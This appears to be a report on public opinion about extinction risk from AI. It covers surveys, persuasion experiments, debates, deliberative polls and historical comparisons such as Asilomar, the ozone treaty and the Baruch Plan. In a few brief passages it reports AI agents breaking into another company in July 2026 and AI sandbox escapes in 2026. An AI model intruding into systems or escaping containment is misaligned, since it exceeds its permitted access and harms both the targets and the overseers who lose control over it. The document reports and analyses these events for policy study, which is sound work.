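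The comparison is less clear for extinction. Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities gave a median estimate of about 15% for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within 100 years. The public's estimate was about three times as high, even though the researchers' question covered more outcomes and a longer period.

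But the most common answer from the public was about 1%. Many people must have given much higher figures to bring the median up to 15%, and some of them may have said 50% because they had no idea. Offering odds such as "1 in 1,000" might also have made the answers much lower, as it did among the college graduates in the study of wording described earlier. So the 15% is good evidence that many Americans do not dismiss the risk, but it does not reliably show that they think the risk is three times as large as researchers do.

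People who use AI more or know more about it seem more concerned that it could cause human extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age could explain part of this. Among adults under 30, 60% worried about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger people also tend to use AI more.

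Frequent users can also be hopeful about AI. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans.

### Outside the United States

Most polls on extinction risk from AI are American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same as in Italy and more than almost anywhere else. The median was 34%, and South Korea was at only 16%. Anyone who assumed that the rest of the world shared American attitudes would overestimate support for slowing AI down.

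British opinion is closer to American opinion. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Yet 43% expected to use it in future, and 26% did not. On each statement, about a quarter to a third of people answered "don't know" or something similar.

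The September warnings also reached Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern that month. Trump's return to office is a less obvious explanation for this rise than for the change among American liberals, though British people follow American politics too.

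## What changes when people are given arguments and time

Most people who answer a poll about AI have only a few seconds to think about each question. Researchers have also measured opinions before and after people read a warning, watched a debate or discussed AI with strangers. These studies show that views on AI can change within an hour, but they provide much less evidence about whether people end up better informed.

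### Does reading about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the 2023 open letters said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines with short summaries about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

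The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved another 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

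| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the critics' claim, and it may be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi wrote down 69 predictions in advance. If all 69 were false and each had a 5% chance of looking true by accident, we would expect three or four to look true. After a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. The same correction weakens most of the evidence that extinction headlines made people more worried about present harms. The clearest result is that people who read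 about extinction thought AI was somewhat more capable of causing it.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction but cannot rule out a small effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried about present risks". Participants did rate present harms as more likely, but they rated the impact of present and existential harms about equally. That is odd if they were picturing everyone's death, and it suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare job loss with human extinction.

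A participant can also rate both dangers higher, whereas newspapers and legislatures have to choose which to focus on. The evidence from governments is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. The Bletchley summit that week focused on the most advanced models, and its British organisers said other forums were better suited to addressing current harms.

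A longer text can have a broader effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence that their views on society changed was very strong, as their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if reading had changed those views than if it had not. There was no clear change in whether they expected humans to lose control of AI, and little or none in whether they expected AI to replace workers.

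The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after people read the articles. The later questions may have invited more doubtful answers, which would make readers seem to lose faith in testing even if the articles had no effect. The question about society was the same both times.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think". This wording made little or no difference to their views. A text's claims about AI may therefore matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person, at least over a single sitting. Experts may be harder to persuade. Field's reading experiment found no clear change in their views, but it was small.

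### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

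Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 messages is fairly reliable. It is less clear whether the ranking applies to the themes in general, because each theme had only three one-sentence messages, a small sample of what a campaign could say. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written message about extinction might have raised the result for that theme.

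This kind of test also ranks messages against each other, so some must come last even if all 18 would work. Nobody in the study signed a petition, and there was no control group that saw no messages. The test therefore shows that people found these extinction messages less compelling than the others, but not that such messages fail to mobilise anyone. To support that broader claim, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare after the open letters and the Bletchley summit, though they accept that search data are a limited guide. Even their best theme may not lead to action, since people in focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

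These findings are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, who asked whether reading about one danger reduces concern about another, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked which danger makes people most willing to act. Both studies are consistent with, for example, a bookkeeper who reads about extinction, finds it more plausible than she had thought, stays just as worried about her job, and then signs a petition about jobs.

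Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who openly want to mobilise the public. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. But they had already concluded from psychology and earlier polls that campaigns should start with more immediate harms, and they described the test as validating that view. They hope that anger about, for example, chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They acknowledge that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots.

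They also recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", even though they had just explained that such stories can make people think these harms are more common than they are. A campaign that follows this advice may win attention for a real problem but leave its audience with a worse idea of how often it happens.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, a Canadian debate series asked its audience whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker had six minutes to open. Rebuttals came next, then about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

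Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

The three-point shift against the motion is weak evidence that the debate changed anyone's mind. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is not known how many people replied. If people who disliked the motion were slightly more likely to reply, that alone could explain the shift.

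The totals can also change only slightly when many people change their minds. Munk Debates (2023) said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but this can't be determined from the totals. In an audience of 1,000, a three-point swing could mean that 30 people switched sides, or that 230 people turned against the motion and 200 others turned in favour of it. Finding out which happened would require comparing each person's two votes.

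The Munk totals also show only agreement and disagreement, so someone who arrived certain and left unsure would still count fully for one side. At an earlier debate on the promises of AI, described by Vice, the audience could vote "undecided", and 29% did so at the start.

Von Wendt, who thinks the risk is serious and admits to being biased, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He suggests that LeCun benefited from sitting next to Mitchell. Mitchell dismissed the fears as speculation, while LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but thought people would keep it safe. LeCun may therefore have seemed to hold the sensible middle position. A reader who replied thought instead that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments. If von Wendt is right, different speakers could have changed the vote even with the same evidence.

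### The Harvard event

Nate Soares gave the March 2026 Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

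About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers that 89 of them gave before and after. People estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar loss of human power by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because it moved from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next.

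People who knew least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

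None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts generally become less worried after such a talk, but the experts did not react as the newcomers did.

One explanation is that the newcomers had the most to learn, while the experts had already heard the arguments. Another is that newcomers are the least able to notice a weak step in an argument or an objection nobody has raised. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares think this is because people felt they understood the question better. But a persuasive talk can also make people feel sure of something they have examined for only an hour.

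Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write the study of their effect. This does not make the numbers wrong, and the paper discusses its limits, including that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, even anonymously. But the study had no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the study overstates the effect.

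The Harvard audience became more worried after hearing mainly from one side, whereas the Munk audience, which heard two speakers from each side, barely changed its views. This is consistent with the choice of speakers having a large effect. But the audiences were different, the events were almost three years apart, and AI was much more capable by the second.

### Deliberative polls on AI

People who go to a debate or a book talk have chosen to be there. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what ordinary members of the public would think if they had the time and information to consider an issue. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the steps:

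1. The organisers choose a random sample that represents the population and ask for its opinions on a list of proposals.
2. Participants read balanced background material.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups.
4. They question experts who disagree with one another.
5. They give their opinions on the same proposals again.

Some organisers also survey a control group that does not deliberate, in case opinions change anyway.

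Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for such events on the grounds that people affected by a policy should have a say in it and understand the reasons for it. But Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the method estimates the judgement of a better-informed public that does not exist, and that participants can choose only among options someone else has written. A politician who follows the result may be acting on a view that most voters do not hold.

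Meta has held several of these events on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in October 2023, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem, what sources they should use and how much they should adapt to each user.

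Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that some opinions changed substantially. Before the discussions, people who did not use chatbots were much less willing than users to accept offensive answers from chatbots. On most such questions, the two groups' views moved closer together. This suggests, more than a shift in the average would, that people were responding to one another and not just to the briefing material. Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10, though people can enjoy a discussion without learning much from it. Most participants in each country thought that AI had had a positive impact, according to Social Media Today.

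A second AI forum, in October 2024, discussed AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) says the forum covered how agents should offer people personalised help without waiting to be asked, and how agents and users should interact. A third forum, in November 2025, discussed wearable AI devices such as smart glasses, including where people should be able to use them.

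All three forums concerned products of the kind Meta sells. None of the six topics in 2023 covered whether companies should build more powerful models or how to prevent a catastrophe, so the results cannot show whether deliberation would make the public more or less worried about extinction. This is partly because a company that pays for a forum has little reason to ask customers whether it should stop building more powerful models, though it has good reason to ask them how a chatbot should talk.

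Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence about what deliberation adds. They compared four American deliberative polls, including the 2023 chatbot forum, with an experiment in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Some participants discussed the 65 proposals from the polls with the model, and the rest chatted about travel.

People who discussed the proposals with an AI model tended to change their opinions in the same direction as people in the deliberative polls, while people who talked about travel did not. But the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. Learning more about a proposal may be enough to move opinion in that direction, but narrowing the gap between the parties may require talking to people who disagree. The comparison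 cannot prove this, because the deliberative polls also lasted longer and took place in earlier years.

### Did anyone act on the results?

Meta says it publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) presents this openness as a way to make products better and safer. When Democracy Technologies asked about the forums' influence on Meta itself, a company representative said that "the commitment is very real" but that Meta was still working out how best to use such input. This is a promise, and to show that the forums had changed anything, Meta would have to publish which proposals it had adopted, which it had rejected and why.

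In spring 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government invited 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI over three weekends. Members of a citizens' panel like this write recommendations in their own words instead of scoring a list, so they can raise concerns the organisers had not thought of. But the recommendations do not show how many members changed their minds, or in which direction.

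The panel also came too late to shape the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed the law's terms in December 2023, before the panel first met. Its members could influence only how officials applied the law or what came after it. A government that wants its citizens' considered advice has to ask for it before deciding. It could also promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date. That would let outsiders see whether it had listened, without obliging it to agree with any of the recommendations.

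### Persuaded or informed?

People can become informed about AI risk, meaning that they know the main evidence and the main objections, without being persuaded to change their opinion. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration became well informed but were hardly persuaded. Someone who hears one good speech, on the other hand, may be persuaded without learning a single objection. A survey that asks only for opinions before and after doesn't measure how well informed people became.

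Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into four groups of 500 and ask whether governments should license the most powerful AI models. Before any talks, 40% of each group say yes.

| What the group hears | Support afterwards |
|---|---|
| The case for licences | 60% |
| The case against licences | 25% |
| Both cases | 45% |
| A talk about gardening | 40% |

The organiser of the first talk could truthfully report a 20-point rise in support, and opponents a 15-point fall. The five-point rise among people who heard both cases is a better guide to what informed people would think, but it could still reflect one speaker's charm, so researchers would need to repeat the test with different speakers.

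They would also need to test what participants know, using some questions whose true answers help one side and some whose true answers help the other. For example, they could ask whether OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, and whether OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking. The answer to both is yes, but the first fact supports worrying and the second supports staying calm, so someone who leaves a talk knowing only one of them has heard only one side. Participants could also write out the argument they reject, and its supporters could judge whether the summary is fair.

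A harder test would give half the participants a sound argument and the other half a flawed one for the same conclusion. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, they would be responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning, such as the speaker's manner. The researchers would have to explain the flaw to participants afterwards.

Researchers could ask people again a month later to see whether the effect had lasted. They could also ask people to divide a fixed budget among several risks, to see what they were willing to give up. The budget question would be a fairer test of the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms, because money spent on one risk would not be available for another.

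Hoes and Gilardi used a comparison group but did not test what people had learned about AI, and Kestin and Soares did neither. For the November 2025 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) measured participants' gains in knowledge and compared them with a control group, but the forum was about smart glasses and other wearable devices.

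## Comparisons with earlier dangerous technologies

It is too early to know how the warnings about AI will turn out, so people who worry about AI have studied older technologies whose outcomes are known. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) and a companion report on the physicist Leo Szilard examine two cases that people often cite as successes. Katja Grace, who later ran the large surveys of AI researchers, wrote both reports for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

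### Szilard and nuclear secrecy

In 1933 Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, the reaction could multiply and release enormous energy. He patented the idea the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Other physicists were not interested, with good reason, since nobody knew of a reaction that worked this way. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks the patent achieved very little (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

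In late 1938, scientists in Germany split the uranium atom. Szilard, by now in New York, asked colleagues to keep their results on fission secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

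Weart's *Scientists with a secret* draws on the physicists' letters and telegrams to reconstruct what happened next. By early April 1939 Szilard and his friends had support from physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark, and expected leading British journals to cooperate. They still needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, but he refused. The French thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. They also feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already done so. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began research programmes.

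The campaign was more successful in 1940. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. That June, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee was holding back all the sensitive ones, with no help from the government.

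MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German bomb project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. But in his most famous warning, a 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, he and Albert Einstein wrote that Germany might build atomic bombs and suggested that the United States pursue them too. Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed when the bomb was built, because the American bomb programme grew mainly out of a British report in 1941. Still, a warning that a rival may build a bomb or AI first is also a reason to hurry.

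### The Asilomar meeting of 1975

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into live bacteria next, but he put the experiment on hold after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. A year later, new methods made such experiments much easier, and in July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists to voluntarily stop some of them. Grace found that all scientists complied.

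The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California, where the Future of Life Institute would agree its AI principles in 2017. They replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and deferred a few others. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, then made the rules a condition of its grants. Companies followed the rules voluntarily.

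The feared organisms turned out to pose almost no danger, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known. Grace found that the meeting did improve safety in laboratories, where many newcomers had little training in handling microbes. It is harder to say whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. The same reasoning applies to the sandboxes that AI developers strengthened in 2026, since making escapes rarer helps greatly if each does limited harm but very little if a single escape would be catastrophic.

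Most of the people who decided wanted to do the experiments themselves. They left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and critics complained that they had invited too few experts on health and the environment. Several participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack described a "shade" that comes over people's eyes when a problem affects their own work. Many participants also wanted to keep the government from regulating them. But self-interest also made them more cautious. On the last evening a law professor explained who might be liable if someone got hurt, which frightened them into agreeing on recommendations the next day.

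The 2023 pause letter asked AI developers for a similar halt, but none of them stopped. Stopping was easier for the biologists because their own leaders had asked them to stop specific experiments that they could already do, most of them depended on one source of money, and few had anything to sell yet. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that such an agreement would be harder today because fields are larger and commercial pressure is stronger. Berg thinks people lost interest in banning the research once they saw that it could make money.

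### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. For ten years the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that every country eventually ratified. The world has since phased out 98% of the substances it covers, relative to 1990 levels.

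According to The Option Space, a blog on AI policy, the ozone hole led to action because much of what a treaty needed was already in place. The United Nations Environment Programme had given governments a place to negotiate. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. President Reagan's administration disliked regulation but backed a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol, began with limits that governments could tighten later, and it used trade sanctions to discourage countries from staying out.

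The dates support this account, since governments had started work before the ozone hole was announced. They adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the later protocol, in March 1985, and the paper announcing the hole came out in May. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that raised concern about earlier technologies, nevertheless lists the convention as one result of the hole's discovery.

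### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its monopoly. J. Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers drafted a plan for a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it. Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto, and he made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets from the survey and then abandoned the plan.

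The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all atomic bombs within three months and keeping its own veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Between 1947 and 1959 the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 to more than 10,000.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes could have produced it. Stalin was set on having a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Inspections would have been a problem even for sincere negotiators, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. AI companies face a version of this problem, as Anthropic did when METR examined its research.

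Governments later settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which had a much more limited role in controlling the spread of nuclear weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls on superintelligence may likewise be far more feasible than a single powerful authority, though Galilei is unsure which lessons of the plan matter most.

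### When warnings lead to agreements

The Option Space compared ozone with three other cases and proposed five conditions that help a shocking event lead to an international agreement:

- a capable international institution already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' interests are aligned
- solutions are ready

The 1986 Chernobyl explosion met all five conditions. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, caused alarm but no harm abroad, and it led to no treaty. After COVID-19, countries argued about where the virus had come from. They took more than three years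 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The amount of harm an event causes is a poor guide to how strongly people respond to it. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. Of the 12 warning signs that AI Impacts lists, only Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to new global treaties. Dolly the cloned sheep harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts includes her among the causes of Europe's resistance to them. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory led to no significant change in policy, although the pandemic killed millions.

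The histories of Szilard, Asilomar and ozone suggest three more conditions: experts agree about the danger, few parties have to cooperate, and people can afford a substitute. The table shows how AI and the two attempts at a treaty rate on all eight conditions. The ratings are rough, and the 1946 rating for expert agreement covers how destructive the bomb was, not what to do about it.

| Condition | Ozone, 1987 | Atomic bombs, 1946 | AI, December 2026 |
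|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree about the danger | Mostly | Yes | On hacking, but not on extinction |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The harm crosses borders | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it has been limited |
| A capable institution exists | Yes | Only a new one | No |
| A workable proposal is ready | Yes | No | For disclosure, but not for a pause |
| Few parties have to cooperate | Yes | Yes | Only for the most capable models |
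| An affordable substitute exists | Yes | No | For some uses |
| Governments' interests are aligned | Yes | No | No |

AI compares better with earlier dangerous technologies than it would have a year earlier, because governments could identify the cause of the July 2026 incidents. OpenAI had records of what its agents did and admitted responsibility. There might be no such records if someone's downloaded copy of a model attacked a hospital. Governments could copy the disclosure rules in California's law into a treaty fairly quickly, but there is no agreed way to verify a pause. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI but no equivalent of the IAEA.

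The comparison with ozone is weakest on companies' financial incentives. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell substitutes to the same customers. Narrower AI systems could do some of the work of more general ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI have built their businesses on increasingly capable models. Governments also have a stake in more capable AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which a larger lead stops being useful.

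AI also develops faster than governments negotiate treaties. The ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The pandemic agreement took about three years to negotiate, and three years before December 2026, GPT-4 was still one of the best models in the world. A treaty that names particular abilities or amounts of computing power could be out of date before it takes effect, so governments would need a way to revise it without negotiating a new one, as the ozone treaty allowed.

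The effect of the number of developers is harder to judge. Only a few companies train the most capable models, perhaps no more than the laboratories Szilard had to persuade, but his first attempt failed because one refused. An agreement among the leading companies might also slow new dangers without controlling abilities already available in models anyone can download.

The biggest difference from 1946 may be that people disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, whereas everyone in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima. AI experts are closer to the position of Szilard and Fermi in early 1939, when the two disagreed about the danger. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that agreement about a danger is not enough for a treaty, though people can act without agreement, as they did at Asilomar, at least for a short time and when they give up little.

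### The trouble with famous cases

People who want a treaty on AI can accurately cite ozone, while people who think one is hopeless can accurately cite the Baruch Plan. The Option Space chose its cases partly because they were well documented and often came up in debates about AI. It also included cases with different outcomes, which is better than studying only successes. But four main cases are far too few to test five conditions, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways.

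AI Impacts describes warning signs as events that lead to policies that matter for decades, so its list will rarely include warnings that everyone ignored. It also acknowledges that it did not read all its sources thoroughly.

Leaving out warnings that failed can make an irrelevant condition look essential. Suppose that 160 of 200 warnings come with a ready proposal, and that one in ten leads to action, with or without a proposal. Then 16 of the 20 warnings that led to action will have had a proposal. Someone who studied only those 20 would conclude that they succeeded because of the proposals, even though the proposals made no difference.

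Knowing the outcome can also distort how people rate the conditions. In 1984 an observer would probably have expected the Reagan administration to block a treaty on ozone. Governments' interests look aligned now because they signed one. Donald Trump's opposition to strict regulation is a serious obstacle to a treaty on AI, but it does not rule one out.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) asks whether early efforts against unfamiliar dangers have so few successes because people seldom try or because their attempts usually fail. To find out, researchers would have to collect the attempts before looking at the results. For example, they could list every warning about a new technology in the letters pages of *Science* and *Nature* between 1950 and 2000, including false alarms and warnings that nobody answered, and draw 200 at random. One team would rate the conditions using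 only documents from before any decision, and another would record what happened.

Asilomar would probably look unusual beside less famous cases. *Trust in Science* describes a similar process for the gene-editing method CRISPR, in which scientists publicly called for a ban on some uses and then held a conference. But in 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies. If only 20 of the 200 warnings in a random sample led to action, researchers could detect a condition that made success several times more likely, but would probably miss one that helped only a little.
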